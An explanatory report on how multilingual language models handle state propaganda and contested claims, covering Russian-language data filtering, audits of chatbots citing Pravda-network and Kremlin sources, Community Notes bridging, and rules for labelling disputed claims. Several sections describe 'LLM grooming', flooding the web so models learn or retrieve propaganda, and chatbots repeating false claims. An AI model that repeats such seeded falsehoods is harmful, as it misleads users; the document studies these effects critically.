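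After applying the blocklist, the team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters, using an algorithm that identifies topics from words that tend to occur together, and deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The model's collection contains 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, so if the deleted documents were of average length, they came to about 4 billion tokens, more than the team had in Macedonian.

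Their reason is that Russian law has made the remaining text one-sided. Under amendments from March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war can go to prison for up to 15 years. The formal offence is spreading false information about the armed forces, so the Russian state has its own definition of falsehood. A law from December 2022 extended the restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Russian text on these subjects reflects "legal suppression of the alternatives", in the team's words, and a model trained on it would treat enforced agreement as what Russians think.

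This is a better argument than calling the text false, and it fits the finding that models describe governments more favorably in the languages of countries with little press freedom. Agreement that a government enforces by law is also poor evidence that a claim is true, because the statements aren't independent, just as copies of a single report aren't. But the argument only supports removing text written under these laws, and the filter selects documents by subject, so it may also remove text that wasn't.

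A report on Russian war crimes by Meduza, a news outlet exiled in Riga, shares much of its vocabulary with a state newspaper's denial of them. The algorithm would probably put both in the same cluster, and the team deleted whole clusters. The same goes for a Russian historian's work on Stalin's terror from the 1990s, or a gay Russian's blog from before the censorship laws. Many people who write in Russian live in Latvia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan or Israel, where those laws don't apply. Because there is more state-approved text than dissent, most of the deleted documents were probably the kind the team wanted to remove. But dissenting text was already scarce, and the filter removed that too. The team could have protected some of it by exempting a list of independent Russian-language outlets before deleting the clusters.

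No other language went through the topic filter. Bergmanis and his co-authors explain that the other languages come from places where people can and do express a range of views on these subjects. That is broadly true of Danish, but the model also covers Hungarian, Turkish and Serbian. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, all pages from Hungarian and Serbian state media, and more than nine in ten from Turkey's domestic state media, come from controlled outlets. These countries also have independent outlets, and none punishes opposition to the war in Ukraine as Russia does. Still, they differ from Russia only in degree, and the team did not set a threshold that would justify filtering one language and not the others. Croatian received no topic filter either, though a far-right group controlled its Wikipedia edition for years.

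Nobody has published a test of what the filter achieved. Training a second model without it would have cost too much, so there is nothing to compare the finished model with. The team did not systematically check for political bias and warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They say suitable tests do not exist for most of their languages, and machine translations of American tests would measure American stereotypes. This is a fair point about Latvian, but BorderLines, the test on disputed territories, already includes questions about Crimea in Russian and Ukrainian. A developer could also train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and compare their answers about the war in several languages.

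Such a test might show that the filtered model answers Russian questions about the war from what it learned in other languages, as the team presumably hopes. It might also show that the model gives little information and accepts whatever the user suggests. If somebody builds a chatbot on the model and gives it a search engine, retrieval will bring back Russian articles on the deleted subjects.

### What chatbots repeat

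The TildeOpen team justifies the topic filter by citing a March 2025 report by NewsGuard, an American company that sells reliability ratings of news sites and data on false claims, including to AI developers. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and found that they repeated false claims in 33% of their answers, The Decoder reported. The network had about 150 sites and copied its material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard and others concluded that the network was "grooming" models by flooding the web with text for them to learn from or retrieve.

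Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, from universities in Britain and Switzerland, disputed both the figure and the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), published in a Harvard Kennedy School journal. They criticised NewsGuard for not releasing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. Working from two countries, they then put 13 English prompts to four chatbots several times. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four did both, using a Pravda link to support the claim.

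The two tests used different prompts, so 5% is not a correction of 33%. With 13 prompts, a slightly different selection could have changed the result substantially. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers. About a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claim presented the network's story as one of several "conflicting reports", which is a false balance that a count of endorsed falsehoods does not include.

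Nearly all the Pravda citations came from narrow questions about details that only Pravda had covered. Alyukov and his co-authors see this as evidence for data voids and against grooming, which they would expect to affect answers of all kinds. But both explanations predict citations on obscure subjects, because a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would have good reason to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, describes how campaigns exploit data voids in this way, and Alyukov and his co-authors accept that somebody may create a void deliberately. The data void explanation does suggest a remedy beyond a blocklist, which is to pay for good reporting on the neglected subject.

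These tests used chatbots with web search, so they provide little evidence of what the models learned in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research unit of the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, examined the training text itself. DFRLab found about 40,000 English pages from Pravda in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, up from 37 a year earlier. The large Llama model it tested finished training too early to include most of those pages. But when given the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times.

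A model had not necessarily learned a text just because it was in the archive. DFRLab could not get the same model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The crawler saved empty pages from a Chinese network because of how the network had built its sites.

### What AI assistants cite

In the largest audit so far, *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies examined the citations in 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They work for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, an international military organisation that NATO accredits but does not command. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by a hostile state in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian.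 For answers in Russian about Sweden's election that year, the figure was 20.9%.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the hostile citations is how the assistants choose sources in Russian. Russian state outlets publish a great deal in Russian, and a search engine that favours pages in the user's language will return many of their pages. Grooming and data voids don't explain the citations well. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of them, and most of the others led to official institutions and openly state-run media. The citations appeared most often on well-documented subjects, where other sources existed, and did not become more frequent as the election approached. A third of Latvia's population speaks Russian, so the problem affects many voters.

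The answers were still generally factual. A page on the Kremlin's website is a good source for what President Putin said in a speech, and a link to it may be the most useful thing an assistant can offer. The centre's more serious criticism is that the assistants rarely told users when a source belonged to a state. Without that label, readers who don't recognise the outlet have no warning to allow for its interests. The word "hostile" also reflects the centre's position. An auditor in Moscow could produce a similar table by counting citations of NATO governments' broadcasters and calling those hostile.

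Other audits find citations of this kind outside Latvia. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London think tank, reports that almost a fifth of four chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. It asked in five western European languages, and questions that favoured Russia drew more of these citations. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found Russian state or state-linked media among the search results for 14 of 98 Russian-language answers and none of the 98 matching English ones. Policy Genome sells such audits, but it acknowledges that a page in the search results may not have influenced the answer. The same caution applies to Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), in which Latvian journalists found that ChatGPT had linked to an article about "political repression" of Russian speakers without directly quoting it.

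### Citing a source and repeating a falsehood

In October 2026, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated "contested or false claims" from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of their answers. The Index is a British non-profit company that has compiled lists of risky news sites for advertisers and received British government money. The Index built the test questions from subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover, so ordinary users would see these claims much less often.

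The headline figure covers very different answers. Asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude replied that Russia's defence ministry said so, that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and that it could not find independent confirmation. Mistral answered "Yes, as of August 2026". The Index counts both answers as repeating the claim. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of the 128 answers each model gave. Over eight attempts at the Volnoye question, Mistral variously confirmed the capture, reported it without comment, questioned it and found no evidence for it.

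Merging "contested" with "false" also makes the figure harder to interpret. The Global Disinformation Index says that Russia has not taken Volnoye, and it may well be right. But control of a village near the front can be uncertain for weeks, and the audit deliberately chose subjects with little or no independent reporting. Some of the claims may have been better labeled "unknown". An answer like Claude's about Volnoye is close to ideal for those claims, and an auditor who counts it as a failure gives developers a reason to make the model say less.

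An answer can cite a state-linked source without asserting its claim, and assert the claim without citing anyone.

| | Does not assert the claim | Asserts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Cites a state-linked source** | Claude on Volnoye, with the ministry named and the lack of confirmation stated | A small Mistral model on President Zelenskyy's supposed cryptocurrency mining |
| **Cites no such source** | Mistral's answer that it found no evidence of Volnoye's capture | Llama, completing the article about biological laboratories from memory |

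Euronews (2026) reported the cryptocurrency case, in which the model supported the story by citing an "investigation" from an outlet under EU sanctions. A citation count would treat this answer the same as Claude's and miss Llama's. It can also undercount, because Claude sometimes searched the web without showing citations. The Index therefore had to identify Claude's sources from the text of its answers.

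Fact-checkers also have to read the answers, and it may be hard to judge whether one is false. After fake videos circulated of rock musicians criticising Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, Armenian fact-checkers asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised him. *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia* (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026) reports that 11 of 24 answers were "yes". One named the singer Serj Tankian, and the fact-checkers could not find any such criticism from him. Their search shows that the answer lacked support, but to label it false, they would have to be confident that they had not missed an interview or post.

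Blocklists control only which sites a model can cite. The Index tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude and compared 34 answers given with and without it. The blocked sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers agreeing with the disputed claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. A larger trial could show whether the claims came from copies on other sites, the model's training data or the wording of the question.

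## Rules for handling contested claims

A blocklist can limit which sites a model cites, but developers still have to decide what the model should say about a disputed claim, such as that Russia captured Volnoye. Developers can choose from at least five rules.

| Rule | Procedure | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus only | Train the model to reject a claim only if the relevant experts broadly agree that it is false | Experts can be wrong, and many harmful claims have no settled verdict |
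| No label | Leave contested claims in the training text, with no example of how to answer them | The model repeats whatever its sources say most often |
| The user's language | Apply the label that the user's language community would accept | Speakers of one language disagree, and a government may control what they can publish |
| Agreement between opponents | Accept a correction only if people who usually disagree both approve of it | Most corrections never win enough approval, including some true ones |
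| Attribution | Train the model to say who makes each claim | A discredited claim can look like one side of an open question |

Developers can combine these rules, and probably should, because they suit different claims.

### Waiting for consensus, or saying nothing

Raza and colleagues propose the consensus rule for model immunization, with human oversight of contested claims. The rule keeps developers from training one community's position on Crimea into a model as fact, but it works only if the developers consult the right experts.

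In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. Large studies, including one of more than 650,000 Danish children, had found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Developers who treated official statements as the consensus would have had to reclassify the supposed link from false to contested, while those who relied on the researchers who study the question would have kept it labeled false.

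Leaving a contested claim unlabelled can still favour one side, because the model will answer questions about it anyway, usually by following the sources it has in the user's language. Users may also take the lack of a warning as a sign that the claim is true. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which warnings on some false headlines made those without warnings look more accurate. A chatbot that often corrects its users might have a similar effect when it leaves a claim uncorrected, though the study was not about chatbots.

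No label is still the right choice for a claim that nobody has examined, provided the developer's records say so.

### Following the user's language

Some answers should depend on the user's language, such as the number of zeros in a *Billion*. Under MacFarlane's relativism, answers about taste might also vary, but the number of people killed in a battle would not.

For factual claims, the rule gives bilingual users two incompatible answers, at least one of which is wrong. It also gives whoever controls the reference source in a language power over the model's answers. Before 2020, a model that followed Croatian Wikipedia would have repeated its false account of Jasenovac. A user's language is also a poor guide to where they live or what they believe. Many of Latvia's Russian speakers, for example, would not want Moscow's account of the war.

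Models already tend to follow this rule without being trained to, as GPT-5.5 did when its documents conflicted. Leaving a claim unlabelled therefore often has the same result as applying the rule.

### The Community Notes formula

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest test of a rule that requires opponents to agree. Users rate each other's notes, and the ratings decide which ones everybody sees. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that until February 2022 X, then called Twitter, used a majority rule that required about 84% of a note's raters to find it helpful. X now looks for notes that people who usually disagree find helpful, an approach called bridging.

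A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". A program tries to predict the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- **μ** is a baseline for all ratings.
- **i_u** is the rater's leniency. It is high for people who find most notes helpful.
- **f_u** and **f_n** place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, with zero in the middle. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating rises. If they are on opposite sides, it falls.
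- **i_n** is how helpful the note is beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes it. X uses this number to decide whether to publish.

The program works out all these numbers from the ratings, without being told anyone's politics. It chooses values that make its predictions accurate while keeping the numbers small. The penalty for a large i_n is five times as heavy as for a large f_n (0.15 against 0.03), so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high i_n only if people on both sides like it.

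Here is an invented example that ignores the penalties. Ninety raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. All have a leniency of 0, and μ is 0.3.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group: found it helpful | 81 of 90 (0.9) | 90 of 90 (1.0) |
| Smaller group: found it helpful | 7 of 10 (0.7) | 1 of 10 (0.1) |
| All raters | 88% | 91% |
| f_n | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| i_n | 0.50 | 0.25 |

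For Note B, the program solves 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1.0 for the larger group and 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0.1 for the smaller one. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.25. Both notes would have passed the old majority rule, but under bridging X would publish only Note A, even though Note B has more "helpful" ratings.

The threshold for i_n is 0.40, and it was still in force in June 2026, when the data in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) end. X also requires f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, and it runs several variants of the model side by side. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X began piloting a new way of combining scores in November 2025 after complaints that notes appeared too slowly.

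### The record of Community Notes

Most notes never reach the threshold. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues report that 9.4% of notes had the status "helpful" and 87.1% still needed more ratings. They also report that the share of helpful notes has mostly fallen since May 2024. Among notes with at least five ratings, Andreou and Sirivianos found large differences between subjects.

| Subject of the note | Published |
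|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| All subjects | 10.85% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

The rule therefore works best where people already agree. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found the same pattern in four national elections. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 6.9% of notes about it reached helpful status, compared with 14.7% of all notes in the same period.

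The notes that X publishes may be quite reliable. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. It is less clear that bridging is the reason. When Bertani and her co-authors had ten people assess 80 notes from before the change and 80 from after it, the later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. Pilarski and colleagues found high agreement between early notes and professional fact-checks, but few tweets had both, and the comparison included notes that Twitter did not publish.

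The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced its American fact-checkers with its own version of Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026) observes in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* that the amateurs behave differently from professional fact-checkers. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. A note can add useful background to a post, but if it doesn't state whether the post is false, it can't be used to label the post as false.

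The formula also measures only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it to 212.9 million ratings, placing each rater and note on two scales instead of one. The first scale matched left and right in politics, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse, but a note about vaccines often has to get support from people on both sides of each divide.

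The bridging formula may not capture the divide between language communities. In all 13 countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, the viewpoint line matched a main division in national politics. Romanians on the left and right could easily approve a note about the Battle of Posada that no Hungarian had rated. Russia has blocked X since 2022, so few people there can rate notes about Crimea. To use bridging for a multilingual model, a developer would have to recruit raters from each community in a dispute and make sure the formula measured the division between those communities.

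Small languages would have trouble supplying enough raters. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes in Andreou and Sirivianos's data are in Greek script, and half of those have 19 ratings or fewer. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes, but the figure would be 11.7%, close to the overall rate, if they attracted as many ratings as notes in general. The lower rate is therefore mostly due to a shortage of raters, since Greek notes fare about as well as others under the formula.

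Slow publication matters less for training than for social media, because a developer can wait months for a note to gather ratings. Who writes the notes may matter more. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to an Indicator report that eight AI bots write half of X's notes. People still rate the notes, but a developer who used published ones as corrections would partly be training a model on other models' writing.

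### When to train a model to reject a claim

None of these rules specifies how sure a developer should be that a claim is false before training a model to reject it. For claims that are either true or false, a simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is false, and suppose the developer can train the model either to reject the claim or to call it disputed. Rejecting a false claim is the right response and costs nothing. The other outcomes each have a cost:

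- **R** is the cost of rejecting a true claim.
- **T** is the cost of calling a true claim disputed.
- **F** is the cost of calling a false claim disputed.

The expected cost of each policy is its cost in each case, weighted by how likely that case is:

rejecting: (1 − p) × R

calling it disputed: (1 − p) × T + p × F

Rejecting is cheaper when (1 − p) × R is less than (1 − p) × T + p × F. Rearranging gives the rule:

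train rejection if p / (1 − p) > (R − T) / F

Suppose that R is 10, T is 1 and F is 2. The right-hand side is 9/2, or 4.5, so the developer should train rejection only if *p* is above 4.5/5.5, about 0.82. If the claim is more dangerous and F is 4, the threshold falls to about 0.69. For a claim that is 75% likely to be false, the expected loss from rejecting it is 2.5. The expected loss from calling it disputed is 1.75 if F is 2 and 3.25 if F is 4, so the developer should train the model to call the claim disputed in the first case and reject it in the second.

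The consensus rule resembles this calculation with a very high R. If R, the harm of rejecting a true claim, is 100, the threshold is 0.98 for an ordinary claim (F = 2) and still 0.96 for a dangerous one (F = 4). A threshold this high is reasonable if the label will be hard to withdraw, as it is once a model has trained on it. It makes less sense for a warning under an answer, which a developer can delete the same day.

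The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. Ten copied reports should not raise *p* ten times, and someone who cannot read the sources should seldom set *p* near 0 or 1. The weight assigned to each kind of mistake reflects how much the developer minds it, not a measurement, and people whose true claim the model rejects might set R much higher.

Value judgments don't fit the rule because there is no suitable *p*. Evidence can change the probability that 15,000 soldiers were killed or wounded in a battle, but no evidence that both sides accept would settle the probability that a war was just, so any number a developer enters is only an opinion. The calculation also treats "disputed" as a mistake whether the claim is true or false, since T and F are both penalties, but "disputed" may be the correct answer for a value judgment.

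Ambiguous claims do fit, but only after someone has specified what they mean.

### Teaching a model to attribute claims

Calling a claim disputed gives the user little information unless the answer also identifies who disputes it. Attribution means reporting a claim as a named party's statement, without asserting or rejecting it.

Creanga and colleagues tested whether prompts can produce this. They took conflicting claims about Vlad the Impaler's night attack at Târgoviște in 1462 from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles, which disagree, for example, on whether the attack was a victory or a failed assassination. They asked a model to summarise the sources under four instructions. Another model scored the summaries from 0 to 1 for neutrality and for how well they preserved the conflict.

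| Instruction | Neutrality | Conflict preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict and state what each source says | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With the plain instruction, the model tended to choose one side's version of the dispute. The last instruction got a perfect score, but it asks for almost exactly what the paper defines as a neutral summary, one that shows the conflict and attributes each claim without endorsing it. So the experiment mainly shows that the model followed instructions for one event, as judged by another model. The historian's instruction is more interesting because it scored nearly as high without mentioning conflict.

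*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter test, which splits an answer into claims and compares each one with every source document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. "Infinite scrolling is good web design" would be in conflict if the documents disagreed. A sentence describing both opinions would not be, because each document would support part of it. A lower score is therefore better.

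Liu and colleagues gave three models 100 contested questions, each with web pages that disagreed. With no special instruction, 51.3% of the claims in GPT-5.4-Mini's answers conflicted with some of the pages. An instruction to be balanced reduced this to 50.4%, and a stronger one to 50.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the stronger instruction raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%. The researchers say such prompts improve awareness of conflicts, but the changes are too small to be much use. The two experiments used different questions and instructions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a general request for balance does not guarantee attribution.

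A vague sentence can pass ConflictScore. "Some sources say yes, others say no" fits every document and tells the reader almost nothing. The grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) fail that exact sentence. They require an answer to say which source supports which position, for example that a regulator's letter says a drug is approved while an older health blog says it is not. A good test of attribution would combine this requirement with ConflictScore's check of every claim against every document.

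### The false-balance objection

Attribution can make a discredited claim look respectable. "Some parents say vaccines cause autism, while health agencies disagree" accurately reports what both groups say, but it leaves the impression that the question is open. Chatbots sometimes do this, as they did with some of the Pravda network's stories.

Some scoring methods could make the problem worse. ConflictScore's simpler measure counts a claim as in conflict if a single page out of ten contradicts it. A model trained to lower that score might learn to mention every fringe view published online. A second measure from the same paper accounts for the proportion of contradicting pages, which helps, but the number of web pages is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

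Creanga and colleagues themselves caution that preserving a conflict does not mean treating all claims as equally valid, and that future systems will also need rigorous fact-checking.

An answer becomes falsely balanced when it leaves out how strong the evidence is on each side. If a claim meets the threshold for rejection, the answer should identify who makes it and explain why it is false. If the claim is below the threshold, the answer should describe each side's evidence without giving both sides equal space. A report of a disagreement between 100 states and 11 should include those numbers.

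Some evidence suggests that models can do this for settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with sceptical users on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that the models did not retreat into false balance. But the study did not test models trained to attribute contested claims, and such training might lead models to attribute settled claims too. Developers would have to test both kinds of claim together. They will also misjudge some claims near the threshold, and treating a false claim as disputed is the mistake that F measures.

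### When "others argue" is honest

Immunization could discourage a model from attributing contested claims to the people who make them. Raza and colleagues list phrases that they consider typical of misinformation, including "some experts believe" and "it has been reported that". They give "While most scientists say X, others argue Y" as an example of false balance.

If many of the false claims in the training data contain "others argue", the phrase itself will predict a correction. The sentence "While most states that voted affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity, others argue that Crimea is lawfully Russian" is accurate, but it has the same form as the example of false balance, so an immunized model might reject it or avoid writing anything like it. The existing test of immunized models could not have revealed this problem because it contained only false claims.

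More detailed labels could prevent the problem. The developer would label the underlying claim separately from the sentence that reports it.

| Sentence | Underlying claim | The sentence as a report |
|---|---|---|
| "Some experts believe that vaccines cause autism." | False | Misleading, because it names nobody and implies a live scientific dispute |
| "Andrew Wakefield suggested in 1998 that a vaccine was linked to autism, and the journal later retracted his paper." | False | Accurate |
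| "Others argue that Crimea is lawfully Russian." | Contested | Too vague |
| "Russia's government argues that Crimea is lawfully Russian." | Contested | Accurate |
| "Ukraine's government argues that Crimea is lawfully Russian." | Contested | False |

As the last row shows, attributed statements can still be fact-checked, because somebody can check whether the named party made them. The training data would need many accurate and inaccurate attributions with the same wording, so that the word "argues" alone didn't predict the correct response. Developers could then measure how often the model rejects accurate attributions. No published experiment seems to have tried this.

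### Four claims under the five rules

| Claim | Consensus only | No label | User's language | Agreement between opponents | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | Reject | Depends on the sources | Depends on the local reference source | A correction may not win over people who distrust health agencies | Name who says so, and add that it is false |
| Crimea belongs to Russia | No verdict until someone defines "belongs" | Often "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian | The same, by design | Perhaps agreement on who controls it | Give each side's position on legal title |
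| The Ottomans suffered 15,000 casualties at Târgoviște | No verdict, unless the figure is impossible | The commonest figure in each language | Each community's preferred figure | At most, agreement that the number is uncertain | Give each figure with its source |
| The annexation was a liberation | No verdict | Follows the sources | Probably yes in Russian and no in Ukrainian | No agreement | Say who calls it that, and why |

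The evidence puts *p* far above either threshold for the claim that vaccines cause autism, so the model should reject that claim in every language. Bridging would be the worst rule here because it would let people who distrust the institutions that did the research veto the correction.

Claims about Crimea need to be separated into factual and legal ones before any rule can work well. "Russia does not control Crimea" and "most UN members recognise Crimea as Russian" are both false, and a model can reject them. On the dispute over legal title, the model can report Russia's argument, Ukraine's argument and the vote in the General Assembly. A developer who thinks the legal case against Russia is strong enough could have the model say so, but should then record that as a legal judgment and keep it separate from the facts about control.

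The calculation can mislead when a claim is too precise, as with the casualty figure. Creanga and colleagues imagine one source that gives 15,000 casualties and another that gives 1,500. Each exact number is almost certainly wrong, so *p* is close to 1 for both, and a developer who took the figures literally would train the model to reject every figure that any historian has proposed. The claim should be only as precise as the evidence allows, for example "more than 10,000". If that claim is 60% likely to be false, it falls below both thresholds and the model should call it disputed.

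The calculation can be applied only to the reasons people give for saying "the annexation was a liberation", not to the statement itself. If someone says that Crimea was liberated because its people voted without any Russian troops present, that reason is false. Someone else may know what the troops did and still call the annexation a liberation, in which case the model can only report who uses the word. One side rejects even the word "annexation", since Russian state media prefer "reunification". A model could avoid both terms by saying that Russian troops took control of Crimea in 2014 and that Russia then declared it part of its territory.

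## Who has the authority to decide

Somebody has to apply whichever rule a developer chooses for contested claims, and knowing the most about a claim doesn't by itself entitle anyone to do so. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that people who know best may therefore rule. His answer to such experts is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor with the right diagnosis still needs the patient's consent to operate.

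Someone can also have authority and be wrong. A court may convict an innocent person, and the verdict stands until a higher court overturns it. People accept this partly because courts hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals. A developer who labels a claim false may do none of these things for the people who believe the claim.

Estlund's test is that authority needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, so the result depends on who counts as qualified. If creationists do, a developer could hardly justify training a model to say that the Earth is billions of years old. Counting only people who accept that Crimea belongs to Ukraine would settle that dispute before the test is applied.

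A developer might reply that users consent, since nobody has to use a particular chatbot. This is a fair defence of warnings that users can see, but it is weaker for labels in the training data, which users cannot inspect, and weaker still for speakers of a language that only one or two models handle well.

### Six candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Accountability | Reach across languages |
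|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Strong on models, uneven on the claims themselves | Commercial interests, with governments among their customers | To owners, customers and regulators | Very wide |
| Fact-checkers | Good with quotations, figures and images | Many depend on platforms or donors | Published evidence and corrections | About 70 languages |
| Scientific bodies | The best in their own field | Varies, since governments run some of them | To members or governments | Findings hold everywhere, but much of the literature is in English |
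| States | Hold the records of their own affairs | Poor when the claim concerns the government | Courts and voters, where these work | Mostly official languages |
| Crowds | Varies with the subject | Good if opponents must agree | Almost none for individual raters | Poor where few people take part |
| Affected communities | Direct knowledge of events and customs | Members may be under pressure | Informal | Usually one or a few languages |

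Developers have to make some decisions about what counts as false, because they choose the training text. Of the possible authorities, only they can directly correct a model after a mistake. But leaving the decision to them lets a few companies settle disputes for people in nearly every country, and those people cannot vote them out.

Fact-checkers publish their evidence, so a reader who doubts a verdict can check it, but they write their verdicts to inform readers, not to determine what a model may say. They also agree least about ambiguous claims, where developers most need help.

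A scientific body has the strongest case for deciding what is false within its field, because its members have studied evidence that few others can assess. Its authority doesn't extend to other fields, so an epidemiologist has no special insight into legal title. Politicians can also overrule an official body. The US health secretary, for example, said he had personally ordered the CDC's new wording on vaccines and autism.

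States can claim a mandate that no company or laboratory has, at least where voters can remove the government. They can also compel a company to fix an error. But states are themselves parties to many disputes over what is false. Russia's law against false information about its armed forces, for example, makes the government the judge of claims about its own conduct.

A crowd is hard to bribe or arrest, and it can include people from every side. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that a model aim for answers that as many people as possible on each side call fair, with equal approval from both. But the Community Notes record suggests that opponents often fail to agree, and a small community supplies few of the raters.

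Affected communities may have first-hand knowledge of the events a claim describes, and they suffer most if a model denies what they went through. But members of a community can disagree, so somebody must choose who speaks for it.

No candidate does well on every count, so it makes more sense to divide the work among them than to choose one. A health agency can supply evidence about vaccines, and a ministry can supply its own budget figures. Neither has to decide whether a developer should delete the pages that contradict them.

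### Bodies that would judge AI statements

The most detailed proposal for new institutions, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), predates ChatGPT. It describes adjudication bodies that would evaluate individual AI statements when someone challenged them, and certification bodies that would assess whether a whole system was reliably truthful. Companies could set these up themselves, governments could require them by law, or the two could share the work.

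These bodies would apply a standard of truthfulness, which requires an AI system to say only what is true. Evans and colleagues distinguish this from honesty, which requires a system to say only what it believes. They prefer truthfulness because it can be judged without working out what a system believes. A system with strong incentives to say something false could also meet an honesty standard by coming to believe the falsehood. But a truthfulness standard can work only if someone outside the system determines what is true.

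No system can be right every time, so the proposal targets "negligent falsehoods", claims that an AI system of the time should have recognised as "unacceptably likely to be false". A current model has enough evidence to recognise that vaccines do not cause autism, but it could not have established who controlled the village of Volnoye when the only reports came from Russian state media. The standard would therefore leave many contested claims alone, which fits Evans and colleagues' aim of preventing egregious untruths without forcing AI systems to conform. Somebody must still decide how likely is "unacceptably likely", and a developer faces the same choice of threshold when deciding whether to train a model to reject a claim.

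Evans and colleagues see a serious danger that political interests could capture an adjudication body and use it for propaganda or censorship. Even without capture, official rulings could entrench current beliefs and make mistakes harder to discover. To reduce these risks, they suggest allowing AI systems to propose unconventional theories, keeping the standards separate from laws on human speech, and not binding adjudicators too closely to precedent.

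The suggestion about precedent carries a risk, because if a body can easily reverse its rulings to correct honest mistakes, whoever captures it can just as easily reverse sound ones. Capture may take only a few people. A small group of administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for about nine years. Evans and colleagues also warn that early standards might persist for decades, as constitutions do.

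### How researchers choose a source of truth

Developers are already building misinformation classifiers without such bodies. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) describes how social scientists at the University of Bristol worked for about eight months with data scientists who were building a program to detect misinformation on Twitter. The data scientists collected roughly 13,000 claims in 41 languages, with verdicts from 115 fact-checking organisations.

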